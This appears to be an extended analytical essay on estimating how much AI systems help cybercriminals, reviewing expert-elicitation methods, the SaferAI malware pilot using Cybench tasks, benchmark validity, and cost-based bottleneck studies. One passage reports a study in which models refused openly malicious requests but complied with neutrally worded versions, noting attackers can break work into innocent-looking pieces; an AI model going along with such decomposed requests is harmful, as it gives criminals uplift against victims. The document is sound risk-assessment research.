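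Experts choose their own confidence levels, so their ranges are not directly comparable. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink the ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 40% and be 60% confident that the true value lies between 30% and 55%. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives a range of about 27% to 60%. If the new range doesn't match what the expert believes, the expert can change it in the second round.

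*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compares two ways of asking experts for a range. In the four-question format, experts say how confident they are in their range, and researchers then convert it to a standard confidence level. The alternative is to ask for an 80% range from the start, along with a best guess. In three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 participants, health experts predicted rates of infectious disease and ecologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. With the four-question format, 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points, but Speirs-Bridge and colleagues describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

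Two of the three studies suggested that the four-question format outperformed the three-question format by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.18, so the benefit could be very small or very large. The participants were predicting quantities from their own fields, and nobody has shown that the format works as well when experts must infer the behaviour of criminals from a hacking exercise.

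When the factor is the probability of a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth question, because people would have to say how confident they are in a degree of belief. The SaferAI team keeps the question. This is reasonable if the experts think of the probability as a rate, such as the number of successes in 1,000 attempts, because a rate has a true value that a range can contain. But the example in the methodology paper is the likelihood that "a cyber crime group" could develop some malware, which an expert could easily read as a single event. Hemming and colleagues advise analysts to ask for frequencies wherever possible, partly to avoid this confusion.

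#### What discussion can fix

Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one put it at 0.50 or less. The remaining estimate was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14.

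In this case, discussion corrected an average that one person had skewed. A median would also have reduced the distortion, and the SaferAI team uses medians to summarise the first round for its experts. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) ran a larger test of the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They found that pooled judgements were almost always better than individual ones, and that discussion improved both.

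The usual way to pool the answers is to average the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately. This is easy to explain, but Hemming and colleagues cite two studies, using data from 73 expert panels, in which it performed poorly. Turning each expert's answer into a probability distribution and combining the distributions worked better. The analyst then has to decide whether to treat a "best guess" as a mean, a median or the single most likely value, because the protocol does not specify. These could differ widely for the number of attackers, where a few very high values are possible.

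### Cooke's method and the missing test questions

Averaging experts' estimates equally gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers the analysts know but the experts do not.

For each test question, an expert gives a range of values and the probability that the true value lies inside it. Suppose three experts each give 90% ranges for 20 questions. The first expert's ranges contain the true value 18 times, as expected for 90% ranges. The second expert's ranges contain it only nine times, so that expert gets little or no weight in the final estimate, however eminent they are. The third expert's ranges also contain it 18 times, but they are so wide that they are hardly informative, so that expert gets less weight than the first.

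The case for testing experts is that analysts cannot reliably pick good judges in any other way. Hemming and colleagues report that experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to how well someone will estimate. The best guide is the person's past performance on closely related questions. Researchers have used Cooke's method to estimate sea-level rise from melting ice sheets and to study the fisheries of the Great Lakes.

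For AI misuse, closely related questions are hard to find. The ideal question would ask how often criminals succeeded at some step when they had a model whose capability was known, but there are no records of this. Analysts could test what experts know about the baseline by asking about last year's ransomware payments, and what they know about AI by asking which benchmark tasks a new model will solve. An expert could do well on both and still be bad at judging how much a model that solves those tasks would help a criminal. Asking experts to predict the results of an unpublished uplift study would come closest to the ideal, but analysts would need many such studies to score anyone reliably.

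The SaferAI team tested one expert in a different way. It gave him the baseline for a ransomware scenario to review, after replacing three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons for them with false ones. For example, the team raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. It cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, and he said he would not expect this step to be a significant obstacle. In all three cases, his comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one.

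This shows that he was reading critically, although the team had warned him that some values might be false. It does not show that the original estimates were right. It also provides no evidence about uplift, because none of the three numbers involved AI.

### The malware pilot

The SaferAI team first tried the method in a small study published in March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues). The scenario is an attack on a company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. A cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to get into the company's systems, installs malware, gains administrator rights, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom.

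The pilot covered only one part of this scenario, developing and deploying the malware. The researchers chose it because writing malware is close to programming, for which there are several benchmarks. They told the experts to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group could use the model without restriction. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%, and the researchers gave the experts this figure as the baseline.

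The researchers then picked five Cybench tasks with first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes, looking for tasks that involved attack skills and had some connection with malware. The easiest was arguably a defensive exercise, since it consists of analysing someone else's malicious script. Four Cybench tasks have longer first solve times than the hardest one chosen, but the researchers considered them less relevant to malware. They wrote a description of each chosen task with the help of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one of Cybench's creators checked the descriptions.

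The researchers invited twenty people, and eleven accepted. Two then had to withdraw, and two more left halfway through the two-hour online workshop. The other seven completed all five tasks, but the researchers excluded two of them after later conversations confirmed that they had misunderstood the question. That left five complete sets of answers.

The published table of estimates lists seven experts, two of whom have no entries after the second task. These two are probably the people who left early, which would mean that the averages for the first two tasks include seven people and the later averages only five.

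The researchers divided the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the description and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it. The pilot followed the rounds of the IDEA protocol but did not test its four-part answer, because the experts gave a single probability each time, without the lowest and highest values or the confidence level.

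The table below gives the averages of the final estimates.

| Task | First solve time | What the solver does | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | Finds hidden text in a malicious script | 28.3% | 27.0% | 27.7% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | Exploits a memory error in a program | 41.5% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | Gets forbidden Python commands past a filter | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
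| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | Escapes from a restricted Python environment | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | Gets past a web firewall to run commands on a server | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues conclude that the models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that saturated Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

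#### Two groups, two answers

On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in group A gave final estimates of 60%, 55% and 60%, an average of 58.3%. Both remaining experts in group B gave 33%. The average of all five is 48.2%, but nobody gave an answer between 33% and 55%. The overall average also depends on how many people from each group stayed to the end. If two experts from group A and three from group B had stayed, and each had given their group's average estimate, the overall average would have been about 43%.

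Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves complex problems would make up for it. They also thought that the harder tasks came close to the complications of real malware development. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems, so they thought a model could solve the puzzles and still add little to a real operation. They also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model effectively.

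Which group reasons better depends on how closely the tasks resemble real attacks. The gap between their estimates existed before they discussed the fourth task, when first estimates averaged 51.7% in group A and 33.5% in group B. Discussion widened the gap because one expert in group A moved from 40% to 55%, closer to the other two, while group B's estimates barely changed. On the last task, an expert in group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether the task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

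So the discussions brought the estimates within each group closer together, which makes the five answers less informative than five independent opinions. Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's estimates could represent the minimum uplift to expect. But these estimates came from two people who had talked to each other, and the true uplift could be even lower.

#### Once or reliably?

The pilot's question was about the hardest task the model "can solve". Some experts wondered whether this meant solving it once or every time, and on the first attempt or after several. The SaferAI team later settled this with its rule of nine successes in ten.

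The experts also wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how skilled the criminals were at using language models and how long they had to succeed. Each of these could change the answer more than moving to a neighbouring task would. An expert in group B started at 75% for the easiest task, when everyone else was between 25% and 35%, and came down to 30% after talking to the group, perhaps because the discussion cleared up a misreading.

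#### Anchoring on the baseline

People tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Experts in the pilot were shown a figure of 25%, and several early estimates barely differed from it, including 25.1% and 25.5%. Nobody can know the success rate of malware developers to a tenth of a percentage point, so these experts presumably added a tiny amount to the figure to show that they thought the model would make almost no difference.

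If so, any error in the baseline would carry over into their estimates. If the forecasters had said 15%, the same experts might have answered 15.1% and 15.5%. Their judgement that the model adds little might still be right, but the absolute probability would be only as accurate as the forecasters' guess.

For this reason, Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background information until after the first round. The SaferAI team instead gives experts as much context as it can at the start, including past rates. This is also reasonable, because if each expert started from a different baseline, an analyst could not tell whether a high estimate reflected a belief that the model helps criminals a lot or that criminals are already capable without it. One solution would be to ask experts for their own baseline first, then show them the official one and ask how much the model would change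 it. Experts can also overlook the baseline they are given. This apparently happened in the later ransomware study with nine experts, where one estimate was only a third of the baseline.

#### Upward drift

The experts worked through the tasks from easiest to hardest, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. This tendency is hard to distinguish from sound reasoning, because estimates should never fall as the tasks get harder. A model that solves a harder task and all the easier ones is at least as useful as one that solves only the easier ones.

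Some estimates did fall between the second task and the third. One expert in group A went from 45% to 40% and another from 35% to 32%. The first explained that the third task was more tedious and required less creativity, so a model able to solve the second might be more useful to the attacker. This is a sensible comparison of the tasks, but the question was about models. A model that can solve the third task can normally also solve the second, and an attacker would benefit from both abilities. This was only implicit in the pilot's question but is explicit in the later methodology paper.

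The upward drift may still have affected other answers. Analysts could measure it by giving half of the experts the tasks in reverse order and comparing the results. Showing all the tasks together does not solve the problem, because experts can still see which answer is supposed to be higher. Experts in the nine-expert study saw the tasks this way, and Murray and colleagues suspect that it encouraged them to give steadily rising estimates.

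#### Little time and few experts

Seven and a half minutes is very little time to read about an unfamiliar exploit and work out what it implies for a criminal operation. Under that pressure, some experts seem to have judged tasks partly by how hard the tasks would be for them personally. One called the fourth task very impressive but admitted they did not understand every stage of it. Another gave 70% for the last task but worried this was too high, because they were bad at Java, the programming language involved.

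Experts in the later study had weeks to work alone. Hemming and colleagues suggest asking no more than 15 to 20 questions a day. At that pace, the 50 estimates in the ransomware scenario would take about three days per round.

Hemming and colleagues also recommend 10 to 20 experts and cite evidence that groups improve only slightly beyond 6 to 12. The pilot fell short of even the lower figure. More experts would have shown whether group A's view or group B's was more common among specialists, and made the average depend less on who had to leave. They might not have settled the disagreement, because people on both sides could see the same task descriptions and still differ about what success on the tasks meant.

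### Between the tasks

The five tasks are far apart in difficulty, and the limit of what a real model can solve rarely falls exactly at one of them. Murray and colleagues therefore fitted a curve through the estimates, plotting the probability of success against first solve time. Their Bayesian method gives less weight to points where the experts disagree and is less likely to fit noise in a small dataset.

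A straight line between two tasks is enough to show the idea. In tests by the US and UK government AI institutes, models of the time reliably solved most Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. That lies between the 7-minute task, for which the average estimate was 27.7%, and the 42-minute task, for which it was 35.6%. Since 32 is 25/35 of the way from 7 to 42, the line gives

> 27.7% + (25/35) × (35.6% − 27.7%) ≈ 33.3%

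This is within the range of 30–35% that the researchers report for those models, although no expert made an estimate for a 32-minute task.

Interpolation assumes that the chance of success changes smoothly between the points. Several experts thought the last two tasks were of a different order of complexity, and the average estimate rises by almost 13 percentage points between the third task and the fourth. The chance of success might climb steadily between 123 and 244 minutes, or it might jump when a model acquires one particular skill, and the five estimates fit either possibility. First solve time may also be the wrong scale, since it partly measures tedium. The average estimate hardly changes between the second task and the third, although the third took almost three times as long.

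The curve's confidence band is wide for the harder tasks, mostly because the two groups disagreed. The band reflects only how much the experts differed from one another. If they had all made the same mistake, the band would be narrow and the curve would still be wrong. The band also cannot include each expert's own uncertainty, because the pilot did not collect it.

A single curve also hides how the experts disagreed. Their final estimates for the hardest task were 70%, 70%, 75%, 38% and 38%, all outside the reported range of 40–65% for a model that saturates Cybench. Three experts expected a large effect and two expected a modest one, but someone who saw only that range would reasonably suppose that the experts thought a value of about 50% most likely. Reporting the two groups separately, as the researchers also do, is more informative.

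Murray and colleagues present the curve as an illustration of the trend, but suggest it could also provide indicative estimates for future models. That seems too generous with five respondents in two camps. Their recommendations for further work are more convincing. They recommend tests that come closer to what attackers do, and research into why experts disagree about whether a test is a good proxy. They do not think more capture-the-flag tasks would help, because the experts were divided over what such tasks imply about real attacks.

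## When a proxy only partly matches the factor

The inference gap is the distance between what a test result shows and the real-world conclusion someone draws from it. For example, an analyst might see a system solve Cybench tasks and conclude that criminals using it will break into more companies. That conclusion involves different software, different people and a different outcome from those in the test. The two groups in the malware pilot disagreed mainly about how wide this gap was.

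How well a test result supports a conclusion depends on the conclusion as well as the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result supports the conclusion that the system can answer textbook linear algebra questions much better than it supports the conclusion that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They argue that conclusions further from what was tested need stronger evidence. By this standard, a Cybench score could be good evidence that a system will solve other competition tasks, but very weak evidence about the size of ransoms.

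### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for constructs, which are attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast constructs with criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly. Hacking ability is a construct, while the share of break-in attempts that succeed is closer to a criterion, because someone with complete records could count the successes.

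With such records, analysts would hardly need to know what hacking ability is. They could check whether attackers succeeded more often when they used systems with higher benchmark scores. Salaudeen and colleagues call this check criterion validity. Without the records, analysts have to infer an ability from the score and then a success rate from the ability. People who study other AI risks have the same problem. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves out criterion validity because the field has no established measure to compare the tests with.

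Benchmark designers often provide little help with either inference. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence for construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. An analyst therefore can't assume that a benchmark's designers have checked either inference. These figures don't show that Cybench or BountyBench is a bad test of hacking, because the review stops at 2024 and covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks.

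Even a benchmark with excellent construct validity may be a poor guide to a risk factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are not the goal, since people use them only to estimate capabilities. A risk model, in turn, uses capabilities only to estimate risk. A perfect test of hacking ability would not show how much that ability changes the number of victims who pay.

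### Three kinds of mismatch

A benchmark may omit skills that the factor depends on, which Salaudeen and colleagues call coverage deficiency. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) wrote a test of 100 requests that an attacker might put to a chatbot. They chose techniques whose answers a program could mark, and they avoided some steps that depend heavily on the particular target. As a result, no request deals with getting into a network or moving between its machines. The test may measure everyday technical help quite well, but it has no relevant tasks for an analyst estimating either of those steps.

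The score may also depend on things that the factor does not require. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, gave a Google model up to 30 commands to solve each hacking challenge. The model often failed because it used a wrong option in a command or invented one. A competent criminal working with the model could correct many of these mistakes, so they lower its score more than its usefulness. Bean and colleagues found a similar problem in the 21.1% of benchmarks that require a specific output format, since a model can know the answer but get the format wrong.

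Finally, the factor may depend on something outside the model, such as whether attackers adopt an AI tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons they might: it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, needs little expertise, or helps them avoid detection. A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of these. The amount of harm also depends on who adopts the tool and what they want.

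These mismatches need different remedies. Evaluators can add tasks that cover a missing skill, relax a format requirement, or let the model retry a command. But no hacking task can measure how likely the police are to catch an extortionist, so the analyst needs another source of evidence for that.

### Five premises behind the inference

Suppose that a new system solves a hard BountyBench task, and an analyst therefore raises the chance that a criminal group gets into a company's network. The analyst is relying on five premises:

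1. Solving the task shows that the system has a certain skill.
2. The skill carries over to unfamiliar, messier work.
3. That skill is what limits the attacker at this step.
4. The attacker can get the skill out of the model.
5. Defenders stay as they were.

#### Solving the task shows a skill

A system may have seen the solution during training. This is especially likely with hacking competitions because participants often publish how they solved the tasks. Bean and colleagues describe how models did significantly worse on new questions like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, probably because they had seen the original questions or something close to them. Models can be trained on test questions even when developers act in good faith.

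Evaluators can reduce the effect of memorisation by using unpublished tasks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did. But memorised knowledge can still be useful to a criminal. Many companies are slow to install security updates, so an attacker can break into them using a known flaw and a known exploit. A system that recognises a BountyBench flaw because it has read the original report could help an attacker break into companies that still run the old software. It would not have shown that it can find new flaws, though an expert reading the task description would probably assume it had.

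#### The skill carries over to messier work

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", a word Goodman made up for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Both descriptions fit the emeralds already examined equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

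Benchmark results have the same ambiguity. A system that solves 30 Cybench tasks may be good at breaking into computers, or it may be good at finding flaws planted in small programs for contestants. Both descriptions fit all 30 results, but they lead to different predictions for a company network with hundreds of machines, where there may be no flaw to find. Telling which is right would require a test that varies the features that separate these tasks from a real network, for example by adding machines or a defender who responds, rather than another 30 competition tasks.

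There is some evidence that skill at finding flaws carries over from exercises to real code, at least in the hands of experts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that in 2024 Google's Big Sleep project used an AI agent to find a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software, and that a company called XBOW was finding real flaws in open-source programs. But finding a flaw is only part of an intrusion. Rodriguez and colleagues object that most hacking tests have a single target and artificial constraints, which they think may distort estimates of what a system could do in a large company's network.

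#### The skill is what limits the attacker

A fraudster might run only ten phishing campaigns a month because he can get only ten web addresses a month for his fake login pages. An AI system that writes his emails in minutes instead of hours would save him time, but he would still run ten campaigns.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that something like this happened after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to Freenom no longer offering free web addresses. Its counts then stayed roughly stable into 2024. If losing a supply of free addresses reduced phishing so much, the work of writing the emails was probably not what had limited it.

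These counts are good evidence against a sudden surge in AI-driven phishing, but weaker evidence that AI made no difference. Criminals who replace human writers with a model may send the same number of emails but fool more people, which would raise the success rate without changing the counts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been adopting the technology gradually, in which case an increase would appear only later.

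The fraudster's limit can also change. If AI made web addresses easy to obtain, he might start running out of time to write emails instead. AI's writing skill, which had been worth little to him, would then become valuable, even though its benchmark score had not changed.

#### The attacker can get the skill out of the model

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so a model may have a skill that criminals can't use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested this with three models available in 2024. They wrote each of their 100 requests in two versions, one that reveals the malicious purpose and one that sounds neutral. For example, the first version might ask for help with a script that hides malware in a web page, while the second might paste in the script and ask why it isn't saving a file. For comparison, they also used 40 openly malicious requests from HarmBench, an existing test.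 The table shows how often each model complied and how often it answered the neutral version correctly.

| Model | Complied: HarmBench | Complied: purpose stated | Complied: neutral wording | Correct: neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The models refused most of the openly malicious requests but helped with almost all of the neutral ones. Part of this difference arises because many of the neutral requests have legitimate uses, and a model would be wrong to refuse them. But an attacker can exploit this by asking for help with one small, innocent-looking problem at a time.

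The low accuracy matters more for the risk factor. About half the answers are wrong, and an attacker has to recognise which ones, so a skilled criminal gains more from such a model than a novice does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that this kind of misuse posed only a moderate risk, even though the models complied about 90% of the time. They judge that chatbots speed up known techniques but don't let attackers reach many more victims or let complete novices carry out an attack. Their reasoning is plausible for the models they tested, but an analyst can't put "moderate" into a risk formula because it isn't a number.

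Getting help with small questions also differs from getting a model to run a whole break-in, which is closer to what Cybench measures. An attacker would find it harder to make a long series of actions against somebody else's network look innocent. In the malware pilot, Murray and colleagues told the experts to assume this, so the estimates provide no evidence for it.

#### Defenders stay as they were

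The baseline success rates come from past attacks on past defences. If companies use the same AI systems to find and fix their own flaws, an attacker with a better tool will face a harder target. Big Sleep, a defensive project, found a flaw that the software's owners could repair before criminals used it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite research suggesting that better ways of using language models to disguise malware may lead to better ways of detecting it.

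How much this helps depends on the victim. A large software company can scan its code with every new model, while a small clinic may not install the resulting update for months. The clinic's defences could stay nearly the same for a while, so the premise is more reasonable for scenarios with small victims in the near future than for those with large companies several years ahead.

Analysts can also hold defences constant on purpose, to estimate the harm if attackers improved and nobody responded. This estimate is a useful warning to defenders, but it will be too high if they do respond, and comparing it with later incident figures will make the experts seem less accurate than they were.

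#### Joining the premises

Good evidence for each premise is not enough to support a conclusion, because the pieces of evidence may be about different things. Reynolds calls this a failure of inferences to compose. Suppose a developer removes the safeguards from its newest model and shows that the model can break into realistic networks. Another team then shows that criminals can get useful help from a free chatbot. Both studies may be right, but together they don't show that criminals can use the chatbot to break into networks, because the chatbot may be much weaker than the developer's model.

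Reynolds proposes detecting such failures by checking whether the end of one inference matches the start of the next in five respects: the object under study, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the example, the object differs. The check would also catch the error of combining a success rate for small companies with a test on a large company's network.

Uncertainty also accumulates across the premises, so an analyst could find each one convincing and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. If each of the five premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is only about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The other 67% does not mean zero uplift, because the premises can be partly true.

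### Two imagined systems

A system could solve every task in Cybench and BountyBench because it has memorised the solutions, but otherwise be no better at hacking than a search engine. Another system could fail even the easiest tasks but write extremely convincing emails.

Suppose an attack has two parts. The attacker first has to trick an employee with an email, which works 10% of the time without AI, and then has to take over the network, which works 50% of the time. The overall chance of success is 5%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

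Experts who see only that the memorising system has solved the hardest task might raise their estimate of its chance of taking over the network from 50% to 90%. If they leave the email step unchanged, their estimate for the whole attack rises to 9%. The true figure stays near 5%, because the system can't solve problems it hasn't seen.

The email-writing system doubles the chance of tricking the employee to 20%, which raises the true chance of success to 10%. The cyber report's risk model would still show no uplift, because it treats any system that fails the easiest task as part of the baseline. The model would therefore rate the useless system as almost twice as dangerous as the baseline and the dangerous system as harmless.

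All five premises are about what follows when a system solves a task. The email-writing system shows that the analyst also needs the premise that a system which fails the tasks gives attackers no useful help. This premise is much harder to defend, because it requires the benchmark to cover every way the system could be useful.

In practice, AI systems are less lopsided than these two. Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number accounts for most of the variation in scores across many benchmarks, so a system that is good at hacking tasks will usually be good at other things too. This is the best argument for using a hacking benchmark to estimate a factor such as phishing success. The benchmark would indicate the system's general capability, which affects phishing success, although other things affect it too. But the correlation comes from general-purpose systems, and it could fail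 badly for a small model that a criminal group has trained only on successful scams.

### Phishing

This problem arises in Murray and colleagues' estimates for phishing, which they based on hacking tasks. An expert who estimates the success of a phishing email from a solved cryptography task has to guess how well a system that solved it can write and research a victim, and the task description contains almost nothing to help with that guess.

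A partial match may not be visible in the results. Murray and colleagues report that AI provides more uplift for initial access, execution and impact than for the other eleven categories of attack step in the MITRE catalogue. Initial access includes both exploiting a flaw in a company's website and sending an employee a malicious attachment. BountyBench is a reasonable proxy for the first but a poor one for the second, so the finding about initial access is better supported for attacks that exploit software than for attacks that trick people.

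#### What experiments on people add

Researchers can measure phishing much more directly by sending emails to people and counting how many click. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite two 2024 studies by Fred Heiding and colleagues as evidence that language models can write effective phishing emails. Heiding and Adam Swanda later co-authored the cyber report, so the team that used hacking tasks to estimate these factors included people who knew the direct method well.

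The timing of those studies suggests an error in the benchmark-based estimates. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved only 12.5% of Cybench. If models of that generation could already write effective phishing emails, attackers get much of the benefit of better writing from systems near the bottom of the Cybench ranking. Experts who spread that benefit evenly over the levels will set the phishing factor too low for weak systems, then credit stronger systems with uplift the attacker already had. Stronger systems might still improve the factor in other ways, such as by researching victims or holding long conversations with them, but hacking tasks don't measure these skills either.

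An experiment on people narrows the inference gap but doesn't close it. A real email also has to get past the spam filter, and a click helps the attacker only if the employee then enters a password or runs a file. The result also depends on which human writers the AI is compared with. Suppose that AI-written emails work exactly as well as those of a skilled human writer. A group that already employs such a writer would get no increase in its success rate, only a lower wage bill or more emails, while an amateur who writes badly could get a large increase. An analyst therefore has to match the experiment's human writers to the actor in the scenario.

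An email's persuasiveness may even be the wrong thing to measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose. Careful people ignore them, so the scammer spends time only on those who are easiest to deceive. This argument applies to mass fraud in which each reply takes the scammer hours of work, but not to an intruder who needs one employee of a particular company to open an attachment, as in the malware pilot's scenario. Scammers also have less reason to screen their victims this way if an AI system can handle the replies at almost no cost.

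Heiding and colleagues also studied the economics of automated phishing. According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, they found that it requires a fairly large initial investment but would probably be profitable in many cases, especially for organisations that target many people. This suggests that existing large operations will make more attempts, but gives less reason to expect many new small groups, since they would struggle to recover the investment. Click rates can't measure either the number of attempts or the number of groups making them.

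A risk model could estimate the phishing step from experiments on people and use hacking benchmarks for the technical steps that follow. The phishing estimate would become outdated as new systems appeared, but it may well still be better than an estimate from newer benchmarks that don't measure phishing.

### When the estimate is too high and when it is too low

Each kind of mismatch between a proxy and the factor can make the risk estimate too high or too low, though critics of benchmarks often assume that a poor proxy exaggerates the risk.

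| Mismatch | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
|---|---|---|
| The test omits a skill that the factor needs | The system solves the tasks but lacks the skill: it can find a flaw in a server but sets off every alarm | The system has the skill but fails the tasks: it can deceive employees but cannot exploit software |
| The score depends on something the factor does not need | The system benefits from it: it remembers published solutions | The system suffers from it: it makes small errors that a human partner would correct |
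| The factor depends on something outside the model | An outside obstacle remains: victims have backups and refuse to pay | An outside change helps attackers: somebody sells the model to novices as an easy-to-use tool |

Experts may avoid these errors, because they adjust for what they know about a test. An expert who realises that puzzles are simpler than real networks will give a lower estimate than one who does not. The estimate will still be wrong if this adjustment is too small or too large. For example, someone who dismisses hacking competitions as games may estimate zero uplift even for a system that could do serious damage.

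An outside obstacle may also matter for one result and not for another. Suppose an analyst forgets that half of all victims refuse to pay, whether or not the attackers have AI. The estimates of harm with and without AI will both be twice as high as they should be, but their ratio will be correct. The analyst can still say that AI increases the harm by 40%, for example, but not by how many dollars.

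### Deriving tests from the attack

All the methods so far start with an existing benchmark and look for the factor it fits best. Lukošiūtė and Swanda instead recommend assessing the likely risk first and then deciding which capabilities to test. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing may give an earlier warning. They answer that researchers can't test everything and have to set priorities somehow. This is a good reason to focus most effort on known attacks, but not to abandon general hacking benchmarks, which may show a new ability before anyone has thought of an attack that uses it.

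Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a version of this approach. They studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit previously unknown flaws. They divided each type into phases and looked for the bottlenecks, meaning the phases that take attackers the most resources. They then chose tests of the skills needed at those bottlenecks.

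#### Finding the bottlenecks

To check which phases are expensive, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 famous attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the direct expenses of every phase and the number of days it would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI. A second expert then reviewed or commented on the figures. The team converted days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that makes up at least 10% of the total cost.

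| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malware or other means of attack) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or destroying data, for example) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to run the attack) | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the attack to the target) | 8.3% | 4 |
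| Command and control (directing the malware from outside) | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation (establishing a lasting presence) | 3.2% | 2 |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all the attacks, not just those in which the phase was a bottleneck. One attack can change them considerably. Without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, the share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%.

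This survey gives direct evidence about what limits attackers, whereas the benchmark-based method leaves that to each expert's judgement. It suggests that a system able to build malware would save attackers more than one that only helped deliver it. But the team chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, several of them by states. A gang that extorts money from small companies with rented malware would spend much less on weaponization, so an analyst would need a separate survey for that scenario.

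#### Cost in place of probability

Rodriguez and colleagues use cost because they think the main danger of AI is that it could make expensive phases of an attack cheap. They compare their approach to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and evaluators could track the price of a fixed basket of attacks as AI improves. The effect of one cheaper phase on the whole attack is

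> saving in total cost = the phase's share of the cost × the reduction in that phase's cost

If AI halves the cost of weaponization, the attack becomes about 18% cheaper (0.359 × 0.5). If AI makes delivery free, the attack becomes only about 8% cheaper.

Costs have two advantages over probabilities. Evaluators can measure them in a test by comparing how long a task takes with and without AI. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2024 analysis by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which found that AI did tasks within its abilities for about one thirtieth of the cost of human labour. Errors in costs also distort the estimate less, because the costs of the phases are added, while the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. Underestimating the cost of delivery by half lowers the estimated total by about 4%, whereas underestimating the probability of one step by half halves the estimated success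 rate of the whole attack.

However, a saving does not necessarily lead to more harm. With a fixed budget, an 18% saving would pay for about 22% more attacks, but criminals might keep the money or choose more difficult targets instead. Estimating the harm therefore requires an estimate of how attackers respond to lower costs, and there is little data on this. Cost is also a poor measure for attackers who lack a skill entirely. A median Google expert can build an exploit with enough time, but an amateur may never succeed. If AI enables the amateur to build one, the change is easier to express as a probability of success that rises from zero.

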